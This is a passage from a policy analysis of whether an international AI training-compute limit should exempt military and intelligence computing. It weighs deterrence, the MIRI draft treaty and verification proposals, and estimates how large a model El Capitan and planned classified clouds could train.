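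Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat of sabotage is realistic because advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. They add that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but they consider the forms that include verification more stable. The original proposal also calls for transparency and inspection to supplement spying. Anyone who cites deterrence as a reason to do without inspection therefore goes further than its main proponents.

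Spying may not reveal enough for the threat to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Analysts could also miss a real leap in ability if it came from a better algorithm rather than more chips. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM, and that verification would reduce them. This is a fair defence of MAIM, but it doesn't support an exemption from verification.

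In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis finds a circularity in the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can only make a precise threat if it can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspections to tell. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line, just as the threat of retaliation protects the American power grid although nobody has specified exactly which cyberattacks would trigger it.

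Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at a large fleet of AI systems developing their successors without human help, which is very different from a compute threshold. A secret training run at twice an agreed limit would violate a treaty but might not provoke anyone to sabotage it, so deterrence could at best replace inspection for the most extreme projects.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that in war games sabotage has slowed AI projects without halting them. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks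 and Khoja respond that even a failed deterrent would slow the rival, force it to spend money on protection and expose its intentions. A training limit, however, is meant to do more than delay a rival.

The state making the threat may also be afraid to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, recall that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China could reasonably decide that an American lead in AI was less dangerous than risking that response. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion from a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, the prospect of retaliation discourages a first strike, but in the model the winner of an AI race becomes so dominant that the loser cannot retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the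 ability to retaliate the wrong test, because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on punishing it afterwards.

Classified sites are a particular problem for MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining exposed to spying and sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* and its defenders advise states not to harden their projects too much, but classified facilities are deliberately hardened, with isolated networks and shielded walls. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Rivals would therefore probably find exempt computing the hardest to restrain by any means short of war.

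Some analysts at RAND, an American research institute, would rather not rely on such threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, emphasize resilience, so that no country gains a decisive advantage by developing human-level AI first. If they are right that a country can withstand a rival's breakthrough, it has less need to know what the rival is training in secret. This is probably the most comfortable position for someone who wants to keep the exemption, though it means giving up on limiting secret training and trying to make it less dangerous.

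### What the exemption has to assume

An exemption does little to weaken a training limit if the exempt sites have too few chips to exceed it quickly. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a classified site with 3,000 H100s would need about two years and eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP, while a site with 30,000 would need a little over three months. A treaty could exempt the smaller site for a while, but better training methods would gradually allow it to train more capable models.

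The exempt work must also stay separate from commercial computing, or the exemption will cover commercial training runs too. Trager and colleagues expect civilian rules to influence armies because the military and civilian sectors share technology and suppliers, but the more they share, the harder it is to keep an exemption narrow.

If exempt computing is neither small nor separate, rivals need to be able to see enough of it from outside. The espionage argument treats a rival's knowledge of classified sites as a danger, while the deterrence argument depends on that knowledge. The two are compatible only if satellites and spies can reveal roughly how much computing power a site has without revealing what it is for. The naval treaties worked on similar terms, since anyone could count battleships without learning the navy's war plans. But a count of chips reveals much less about what a state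 has trained than a count of battleships revealed about its fleet.

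## The case for putting military and intelligence computing under the limit

The argument for including military and intelligence computers is that exempting them would move the race from commercial data centres to secret ones. A cap on training would bind a state's companies, but the state itself would be limited only by the capacity of its exempt computers. Rivals could see this, and since each would have the same right to exempt its own computers, each would have a reason to build up exempt capacity before the others did.

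### Testing the argument

The most certain part of the case is how much computing an exemption could allow. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 exempt H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that a control regime must cover any capacity large enough to violate the agreement. They reason that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory into a monitored building, the parties need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If a buyer were exempt, new chips could keep reaching unmonitored buildings indefinitely.

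Exempting even a small share of the world's chips could be risky. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ties the risk to the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A thousandth of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents is 15,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six and a half months.

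An agency with 100,000 chips may still not be able to carry out a large training run. It may need most of the chips to run existing models or process satellite images, and it may lack engineers who can manage the run. But it could drop its other work in a crisis, so a cautious rival has to plan around how the exempt chips could be used.

Rivals will know that an exemption exists, but they may not know how much computing it covers. The treaty's drafters expect that if states merely volunteered chips for monitoring, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. The drafters also think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet. States might therefore build exempt sites in response to rival sites that don't exist.

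The last step, from suspicion to a build-up, is the least certain. If leaders accept a cap because they believe a larger model could escape human control and kill everyone, building one in secret would endanger them too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a government might cheat anyway because it would keep most of the benefits of a stronger model, while the danger would fall on all of humanity. A government that considers the danger fairly small may race even if it would prefer everyone to stop. The pressure to build is therefore stronger the more a government doubted the danger when it signed.

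A rival could also misread an army's purchase of chips for translation or logistics and start a build-up, even if no one wanted a forbidden model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that worries about unverified or secret data centres could keep an AI race between governments going in secret. No training treaty exists, so this argument rests on incentives rather than on a record of what states have done.

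### Whether a small exemption could be harmless

How much computing can be exempted without harm depends first on the threshold. Exempting 1,000 H100s would make a limit of 10^24 FLOP ineffective but would hardly affect a limit of 10^26. By the draft treaty's estimates for 8-bit training, those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26.

Exempting every small site is riskier than exempting a small total amount of computing, because a state can spread one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each doing the work of a single centre with 100,000. They think a government set on cheating could easily afford this, even if it cost 30 per cent more.

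A safe ceiling also falls as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and Thiergart assume, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about this. They argue that better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the largest developers will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences. It may therefore be enough to govern the most advanced models at any given time. This is a fair reason to tolerate a small exempt estate if companies are still training ever larger models under safety rules. The argument is weaker under a fixed cap, because the cap holds back everyone who obeys it, and an exempt estate would need to go only slightly above it to produce the world's most capable model.

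There is no agreed figure for how much evasion would matter. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states could check each other's AI computing, aims for any evasion to be either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential". It asks readers what scale of evasion would be consequential, and whether defeating a treaty meant to slow AI down would take several secret training runs.

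### A limit with no military exception

The draft treaty, published in November 2025, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. The treaty deliberately sets the 10^24 limit below what developers were already using in 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24), to leave a margin for better methods.

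These limits bind governments directly. Under Article IV, each state promises not to conduct larger training runs itself or permit others to. The article also lets the treaty's technical body authorize carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. It does not mention military uses. The United States and China, the two initial members of the governing council, can each veto any carve-out.

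Suppose an intelligence agency has 500 H100s in a secure building and uses them only to search intercepted messages. Article V requires states to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, so the agency's government would have 120 days to declare the site. The government would have to list the location, type and number of the chips, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. If the agency wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, the government would first have to show the technical body the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take data away, and the commentary lists classified data among the things these restrictions should protect.

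Article VII allows for some secrecy by letting sensitive sites have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. The commentary acknowledges that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but says someone must still verify that their data centres are not used for dangerous AI work. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. The drafters admit that different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if states thought them unfair.

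The treaty's approval rule for inspections is a weakness that could act as an exemption, though the text does not call it one. Article X allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the council must approve each one by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own military base, while a state without a council seat could not. Either of the two countries can also veto the technical body's decisions, which might include an order that a site's chips be shut down. Routine monitoring of declared sites would continue, so the veto would matter most for a suspected secret site.

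The drafters doubt that spies can learn much about work inside military facilities, so they rely partly on whistleblowers. The treaty protects public officials and contractors who report violations, offers them asylum and cancels any contract terms that would silence them. California's AI law, by contrast, does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract.

The closest thing to a national-security clause is the right to withdraw. A state may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests", but it must first give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

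### Secret work under a checked limit

Aarne and Petrie's proposal would let governments keep more of their work secret. It would fit AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can certify facts about the chips' work without revealing the rest. They think these processors could matter more for international verification in government or even military data centres than in commercial ones. Such a data centre could stay cut off from outside networks and release only short statements of compliance. A rival would learn that no training run had exceeded the limit, but not what the models were for.

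Governments could matter more than companies because their unverified training runs could be harder to detect. A company that spends billions on a model usually wants to sell it, and once the model is public, anyone can ask for its verified training record. If there isn't one, people will know that an unverified run took place. A ministry can use a model for years without showing it to anybody.

The draft treaty and Aarne and Petrie's proposal both apply the limit to military computing, but they differ mainly in what a rival sees. Under the treaty, inspectors approve each medium-sized run in advance and can examine its code. Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, a rival has to trust a device. The treaty's drafters estimate that chip-based monitoring a capable state could not secretly defeat is still two to five years away, so they want inspectors in the meantime.

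A statement of compliance covers only the chips that carry the device. Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be very hard to prove that a government has no secret data centres, partly because it could pressure companies into falsifying records. A state could also divert chips to a secret site and report them as ordinary losses. Checks on known military sites therefore need to be combined with chip accounting.

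### Ways to narrow an exemption

If states insist on an exemption, they can still limit what it permits. The most direct way is to cap exempt compute, because a cap replaces an unknown real limit with an agreed one. Aarne and Petrie note that states could cap total data-centre compute with good chip tracking alone, without special hardware. But a cap on chips doesn't limit how long they run.

Rivals also need to know how close each state is to the ceiling. If a state declared the total computing power of its exempt sites but kept their locations secret to protect them from missiles, its rivals couldn't check the total, because they couldn't count chips in buildings they couldn't find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists places where unreported chips could be: at sites not declared as data centres, or in the server rooms, supposedly chip-free areas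 and secret rooms of declared data centres. The draft treaty's plan for reaching a full agreement in stages includes a compromise, in which the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the locations and capacities of data centres every year.

Separating AI chips from sensitive military sites would make a declared total easier to check. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres inside such sites, because verification there could be much harder. If the chips were in their own building, inspectors could count them without walking past code-breaking equipment. But the data on the chips would still be secret, and some agencies would refuse to send it off-site. Gathering chips in a few known buildings also makes them easier to destroy. Few generals would consider that an advantage, but the treaty's drafters do, because it helps others stop a violation.

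A ban on moving civilian chips into exempt sites would prevent a sudden expansion of exempt computing in a crisis, but agencies could still buy new chips, so exempt computing would also need a ceiling. An agency could also rent civilian chips remotely, or bring in a partly trained model and continue training it on its own machines. The ban would therefore have to cover models as well as hardware.

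Reciprocal terms would give each side the same ceiling and the same access, which makes a narrow exemption easier to defend at home. Aarne and Petrie suggest that verification of military systems could last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped cooperating. That works for access, because a state that shuts out inspectors loses its own right to inspect. It works badly for the ceiling, because each state would respond to the other's extra exempt computing by building more of its own, which is the race the ceiling was supposed to prevent. Equal ceilings also favour a state with a large commercial AI industry, because it can expand its exempt sites faster if the agreement collapses.

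An expiry date would keep a temporary exemption from becoming permanent through neglect. It would also matter when the parties disagree, because under the draft treaty a proposal that lacks consensus fails. An exemption with no expiry date would therefore continue until both powers agreed to end it, while one that expired after three years would end unless both agreed to renew it. Expiry would not undo a model the state had already trained, and a state that expected to lose its exemption might rush to finish a large training run.

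### One clause in numbers

Suppose two rivals cap training at 10^26 FLOP but let each other keep up to 2,500 H100-equivalents in exempt sites. Each must declare its total every year, and neither may move civilian chips into those sites. The exemption lapses after three years unless both renew it. The table shows the largest single run that different ceilings on exempt chips would allow if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

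| Exempt H100-equivalents | Three-year run, 16-bit | Three-year run, 8-bit | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^25 | 23 days |
| 2,500 | 9.4 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 12 days |
| 5,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 6 days |

At 16-bit precision, even a run lasting the full three years would stay just below the cap. At 8-bit, the same chips would reach nearly twice the cap, so a careful negotiator would ask for a ceiling of about 1,300 chips. The other side could reasonably object that nobody trains one model for three years. If both sides assumed that no run lasts longer than six months, they could allow about 16,000 chips at 16-bit. But outsiders can't tell how long a run in an exempt site has lasted, so the higher ceiling would depend on the operator choosing to keep runs that short.

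The clause bans moving chips but not models. A company could therefore lawfully train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and give a copy to the state, which could lawfully continue training it on the 2,500 exempt chips. At 16-bit, those chips would need only 117 days to add the last 10^25 FLOP and reach the cap, and any further training would exceed it.

The declared total is another weak point. If a state declared 2,500 chips but had 12,500, it could reach the cap in under eight months. The clause gives the other side no way to check the total, so it would have to rely on its own intelligence and whatever chip accounting the treaty provides.

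Better training methods would make the ceiling less effective even if both sides were honest. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run at the start of the third year would match one that used nine times as much compute when the treaty was signed. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the ceiling to about 830 chips in the second year and 280 in the third. Few armed forces would accept a clause that took away two-thirds of their exempt chips every year.

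The same clause would not work under the draft treaty's lower limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 2,500 chips would pass in 12 days. To keep a three-year run below that limit, the clause would have to cap exempt chips at about 26 at 16-bit precision or 13 at 8-bit. The draft already lets anyone, including an army, keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, so an exemption large enough to interest a military would also allow training runs above the limit.

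### Whether great powers would agree

The main objection is that the countries that matter most would refuse to join a treaty that covered this computing. A government that will not tell its own legislature how an intelligence agency uses its computers is unlikely to tell a rival. If the choice is between a treaty with an exemption and no treaty, insisting on full coverage could leave everyone worse off.

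The paper proposing the draft treaty concedes that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to accept a halt. It argues that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. To make agreement easier, it suggests that states could begin with joint declarations and confidential disclosures and accept binding limits later. Sensitive sites would have lighter checks, and the two leading powers would keep their vetoes and run their own verification.

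Aarne and Petrie suggest an easier way to start, in which states verify particular claims informally to build confidence and later turn the practice into a treaty if they wish. Devices that released only statements of compliance would also answer part of the objection, because a government could prove it had obeyed the limit without disclosing its files.

Scher and Thiergart largely avoid the problem by assuming worldwide political will like that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They acknowledge that monitoring military data centres could create security risks, but expect the danger from AI to outweigh those risks in most cases. A defence ministry that considers AI less dangerous would weigh the same risks and reach the opposite conclusion.

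The replies show that full coverage is possible if leaders become frightened enough, but fear could also persuade them to race. The drafters make their best practical point when they ask governments to avoid building covert data centres even before any treaty exists, because such sites would make an agreement harder to reach.

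## How large a model classified computers could train

How much an exemption weakens the limits depends on how many chips the exempt agencies own. Governments keep most of those numbers secret, but they publicize some of their largest machines, and their suppliers publicize the contracts. The best-documented classified computer is El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US nuclear-weapons laboratory. If it did nothing else, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months and pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under a day.

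### The nuclear-weapons laboratories

El Capitan belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose scientists simulate ageing warheads because the United States no longer conducts explosive nuclear tests. *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*, from the chipmaker AMD, which supplies the machine's chips, describes classified work as El Capitan's main job, while a smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, handles open science. Scientists at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories also use El Capitan, according to *Introducing El Capitan* (2024) in Livermore's magazine, Science & Technology Review. The site can supply 85 megawatts. El Capitan needs about 35, and the laboratory planned the rest so that a second machine of the same class could run alongside it.

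Los Alamos National Laboratory has ordered two supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Full deployment is due in 2027 and 2028, with a first small part of Mission due in late 2026, according to the lab's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). Vision is for open science, but Mission will run "exclusively in the classified space", according to an earlier lab announcement. NVIDIA lists 2,300 standalone CPUs (general-purpose processors) in Mission's planned configuration. It also mentions GPUs, the chips that matter for training, but not how many.

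Los Alamos expects each new GPU to have more than 12 times the AI performance of the GPUs in its current Venado machine, which are of the H100's generation. At that ratio, about 3,700 of the new GPUs would equal El Capitan. But the laboratory does not state the numerical precision behind the 12-fold figure. If it compares lower-precision arithmetic on the new chip with higher-precision arithmetic on the old one, the gain in training would be smaller.

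### Commercial clouds and Army land

In November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for the US government, across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. The total includes GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified data, and there is no separate figure for the two classified regions. Agencies will be able to train models there as well as run them, on Amazon's own chips or NVIDIA's, according to insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing* (2025). In June 2026 Amazon launched a Secret cloud for contractors and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, as Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*.

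CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI companies, announced in July 2026 that it would install its platform inside SCIFs, the accredited secure rooms described earlier, for US intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. The defence contractor Leidos will handle accreditation and security (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

The U.S. Army is offering land to private companies, which would pay the full cost of building data centres on it. The Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) names two sites, Fort Bliss in Texas, where the investment firm Carlyle would build, and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the developer CyrusOne would build. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Fort Bliss should start with about 100 megawatts of computing in 2027 and need 3 gigawatts by 2029.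 Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, and the military would have a more secure portion. The two sides were still negotiating in the spring of 2026. Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026) reports that by November the Army was inviting bids for power plants and data centres on nine more bases, with a deadline of 18 January 2027.

A data centre on a military base is not necessarily classified, and a military-owned "AI supercomputer" may be very small. The one the Naval Postgraduate School switched on in July 2026 has 72 GPUs, according to Edwards (2026) in *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*.

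| Computing | Status in late 2026 | Published size | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Running classified work | 44,544 accelerators, about 30 MW in use | How much of its time goes to AI |
| Mission | Due 2027–28, classified only | 2,300 standalone CPUs | Number of GPUs |
| Amazon's government regions | Expansion announced | Nearly 1.3 GW | Classified share |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | Announced July 2026 | None | Number of chips and sites |
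| Fort Bliss | Lease under negotiation in spring 2026 | 100 MW in 2027, 3 GW by 2029 | Size of the military's portion |
| Dugway | As Fort Bliss; due fiscal 2029 | 1,201 acres | Power, and the military's portion |
| Intelligence agencies' own machines | Unknown | None | Everything |
| Chinese military and intelligence machines | Unknown | None | Nearly everything |

### China's machines

For several years China's fastest supercomputers were missing from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking that relies on operators to submit their own results. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that China stopped submitting in 2023, while Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts the change around 2021, after the United States had blacklisted a Chinese supercomputing centre and a manufacturer. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder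 of the ranking, has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit. By his account, China had fast machines but wanted to avoid American attention. Outsiders learned of two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, from scientific papers. Tianhe-3 was built by the National University of Defense Technology, which trains officers for the Chinese armed forces.

That absence ended in June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place, ahead of El Capitan. It kept the position in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), which counts 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones on the list. Tom's Hardware suggests two reasons for the change of policy. LineShine reportedly had no public funding, which made disclosing it less risky, and it uses only Chinese parts, so the United States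 cannot cut off the supply.

LineShine has no GPUs, so it is weaker for training than its rank implies. The ranking measures 64-bit arithmetic, which simulations need because small errors accumulate, but training can use 16 bits or fewer. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that on a separate test of mixed-precision arithmetic, LineShine reached 7.92 × 10^18 operations per second and El Capitan reached 16.7 × 10^18. At its test speed, which is optimistic for training, LineShine would need about 35 hours for 10^24 FLOP and nearly five months for 10^26.

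LineShine is an openly acknowledged civilian machine, so its return to the list is not evidence of what the Chinese armed forces have. The earlier gap shows that little can be inferred from such a list about a government that prefers not to submit its machines.

### The El Capitan calculation

The formula from the first section starts with the number of chips. El Capitan had 11,136 nodes with 44,544 MI300A chips when it first topped the TOP500 ranking in November 2024, Tom's Hardware reported from the laboratory's and AMD's announcement. That matches the laboratory's description of four chips per node. The June 2026 ranking lists 11,340,000 cores (TOP500, 2026), which at 252 cores per chip implies 45,000 chips, one per cent more.

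For the speed of each chip, AMD (2025) gives a peak of 980.6 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The same data sheet has a figure twice as high for "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the numbers in a calculation. Ordinary training doesn't use it, so the lower figure is the right one. At 30 per cent of peak, the sum for 100 days is:

44,544 × (980.6 × 10^12) × 0.3 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

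At that rate, El Capitan would pass 10^24 operations in 21 hours, the EU's threshold of 10^25 in just under nine days and the American states' threshold of 10^26 in 88 days. Using the speed in the TOP500 ranking would give 640 days for 10^26, because that speed is for 64-bit arithmetic.

The 30 per cent is an assumption, and the answer moves in proportion to it:

| Share of peak | 30 days | 100 days | One year | Time to reach 10^26 |
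|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 265 days |
| 20% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 132 days |
| 30% | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 88 days |
| 40% | 4.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 66 days |

Training in 8-bit would roughly halve these times. Using a quarter of the machine would make every run take four times as long, so a 10^24 FLOP run would still take only three and a half days, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take almost a year.

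El Capitan scored about 38 per cent of its 16-bit peak on the mixed-precision test, which provides a rough check on the assumed rate. The chips and the network can sustain something like that rate on large matrix calculations, which also make up most of the work in training. But such tests are short. El Capitan's first ranking run took 1.75 hours, according to Lockwood's *El Capitan*, whereas a training run has to keep going for months as parts fail. Between 20 and 35 per cent of peak seems a fair guess for a competent team, and a first attempt could well do worse.

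### Compared with commercial training

A government that trained a model on El Capitan for 100 days would reach about the scale the industry had reached with Grok-3 in February 2025. AI companies seldom publish the compute used to train their newest models, so any comparison with the largest runs of 2026 has to rely on cluster size. A company training on 200,000 H100s, which is within the range the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, would perform 6.8 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of peak. That is six times El Capitan's total, and many newer chips are much faster than the H100.

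Reuters cites a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, which found that xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Most cloud companies don't submit their AI clusters to the supercomputer ranking. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if they did.

El Capitan's roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents are about 0.3 per cent of the world's stock. Five American cloud companies held about 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, according to an estimate that 翁 (2026) attributes to Epoch AI in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts at full load, far less than the industry's new campuses near Fort Bliss. Meta's will need 1,000 megawatts, and Oracle is seeking 2,450 megawatts for the one it is building with OpenAI, according to The Texas Tribune.

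The publicly known classified machines could therefore exceed most proposed limits, but none could keep up with a leading company. The planned clouds might have roughly enough capacity to do so. If Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts did as much work per watt as El Capitan, they would equal about 44 El Capitans. If only a tenth of that were classified and available for one run, it would reach 10^26 operations in 20 days and 5 × 10^26 in 100. No government has announced such a run, and a cloud that serves many agencies from several sites can't easily be devoted to one job.

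### What a run needs besides chips

Chips in a large training run process different pieces of text, then combine their results to update the model's weights. If they exchange results too slowly, they sit idle and the run achieves a smaller share of the machine's peak speed. El Capitan has an advantage here over a cloud designed for thousands of separate customers, because weapons simulations also require all parts of the machine to stay synchronized. But it is limited by having only four chips in each node. In a typical four-chip AMD design, each chip has 384 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to its neighbours but at most 50 to the outside network. The small Naval Postgraduate School machine joins 72 GPUs in one system, which makes it easier to split a very large model among them.

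Memory is less of a problem. Training a model with a trillion weights usually takes around 16 terabytes of memory, which 125 of El Capitan's chips can provide. The machine also has fast local storage for saving the state of a long job, so engineers could restart a run after a failure without losing much work.

The text for pre-training would not be hard to obtain either. Ten trillion words of English come to about 60 terabytes, which staff could copy onto an isolated network from a few dozen ordinary drives. Data for the later stages of training is scarcer. Companies pay experts to write and grade answers, and they learn what their models get wrong from hundreds of millions of users. A secret programme would not have those users, though it might have data that no company could buy, such as decades of weapons simulations.

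People may be the tightest constraint. Few engineers have managed a training run on tens of thousands of chips, and those who have can earn far more at a company than in government. They would also need security clearances. Constantin makes a similar point about the CoreWeave deal, which is limited by clearances rather than chips. Software is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The laboratory spent years adapting its simulation programs to El Capitan, but AMD's software already supports PyTorch and JAX, the standard tools for training. Government networks also lag behind commercial ones in the AI tools that speed up such work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a US official who said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could replace four hours on government systems.

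Training a large model would also displace a machine's assigned work. A run of 10^26 would occupy all of El Capitan for almost three months, and three laboratories would have to postpone simulations that they consider essential to the nuclear deterrent. A government would need a strong reason to accept that delay when it could ask a company for a better model. A run of 10^24 would take only a day. If officials buy a machine partly to train models, training is part of its assigned work and doesn't displace anything. The NNSA, which runs the US nuclear-weapons laboratories, already connects its Mission and Vision machines with the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration programme to combine the laboratories' supercomputers with AI (NNSA 2026).

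### Starting from an existing model

All these figures assume that the agency starts from random weights, which it has little reason to do. It could instead download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3, load it onto an isolated machine and continue training it. Even repeating DeepSeek-V3's original training would take El Capitan less than three days.

Vincent reports that the Pentagon already uses commercial frontier models on its classified systems. Running a company's model does not necessarily give the customer the right, or the technical access, to retrain it. With the company's consent, however, an agency would need far less classified computing to produce a strong model. Suppose a company has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which El Capitan would need more than a year to match. The agency could add another 10^25 FLOP in nine days on El Capitan. It would then have one of the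 strongest models in the world, adapted to its own purposes, with about two per cent of the training done on a classified machine.

Fine-tuning usually takes even less compute. Heim and Koessler give one per cent of the original training compute as typical, so fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations would occupy El Capitan for less than a day. The draft treaty sets a lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model, which El Capitan would reach in about two hours. A rule that counted only the operations performed at the exempt site would miss nearly all the compute used to make a model that was only fine-tuned there.

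Reinforcement learning complicates the count in a different way. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, and chips that generate text are idle most of the time, waiting for data from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each word, at two operations per weight, and El Capitan manages only 5 per cent of its peak. It would still produce more than 900 billion words a day, enough for over 90 million attempts of 10,000 words each. This would add only 1.9 × 10^23 operations a day to the official total, a sixth of the rate in ordinary training. An agency could therefore improve a model substantially while its count rose only slowly towards a threshold.

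The work also divides more easily between sites. Machines that generate attempts need updated weights from time to time, but they don't have to exchange results at every step. So several medium-sized classified data centres could contribute to one model even if the links between them were too slow for pre-training.

This method works best where a computer can grade the answers, as in programming, breaking into computer systems or designing parts that a simulator can test. Security agencies care about all of these, and the weapons laboratories have some of the best simulators. An agency could therefore have the best model in one narrow field while remaining well behind in general ability. That lead would not be guaranteed, because companies use the same method with many more chips.

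### What the numbers mean for an exemption

Exempt machines are large enough to matter under a strict cap. El Capitan alone has nearly 18 times the 2,500 H100-equivalents allowed by the sample clause in the previous section. The United States would have to open El Capitan to inspection, switch most of it off or insist on a ceiling of at least 44,000 H100-equivalents, which would let a state reach 10^26 operations in three months. Negotiators could not exempt simulation computers as a class either, because the chips that simulate a warhead can also train a language model.

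The case for an exemption is stronger if the rule lets companies keep training larger models, as the American state laws do. El Capitan would still be well behind the industry if it were exempted from such a rule. But the draft treaty would make everyone else stop at 10^24 operations, and an exempt El Capitan could train a model with a hundred times that much computation in 88 days.

No public evidence shows a classified programme anywhere near the scale of the leading companies, so supporters of full coverage should be careful about claiming that one exists now. Their better argument is about timing, because most of the large classified capacity known to the public has not been built and no agency depends on it yet.

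Companies would also own most of that capacity and share some of the sites with the military. A negotiator who knew the classified share of Amazon's expansion and the size of the secure portion at Fort Bliss could estimate how much training an exemption would allow in 2029 far better than from El Capitan's capacity.

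## Whether inspectors can check a classified facility without learning its secrets

An inspector checking a training limit needs site information that a foreign intelligence service would also want. The table builds on the questions Daley said a monitor would have to ask.

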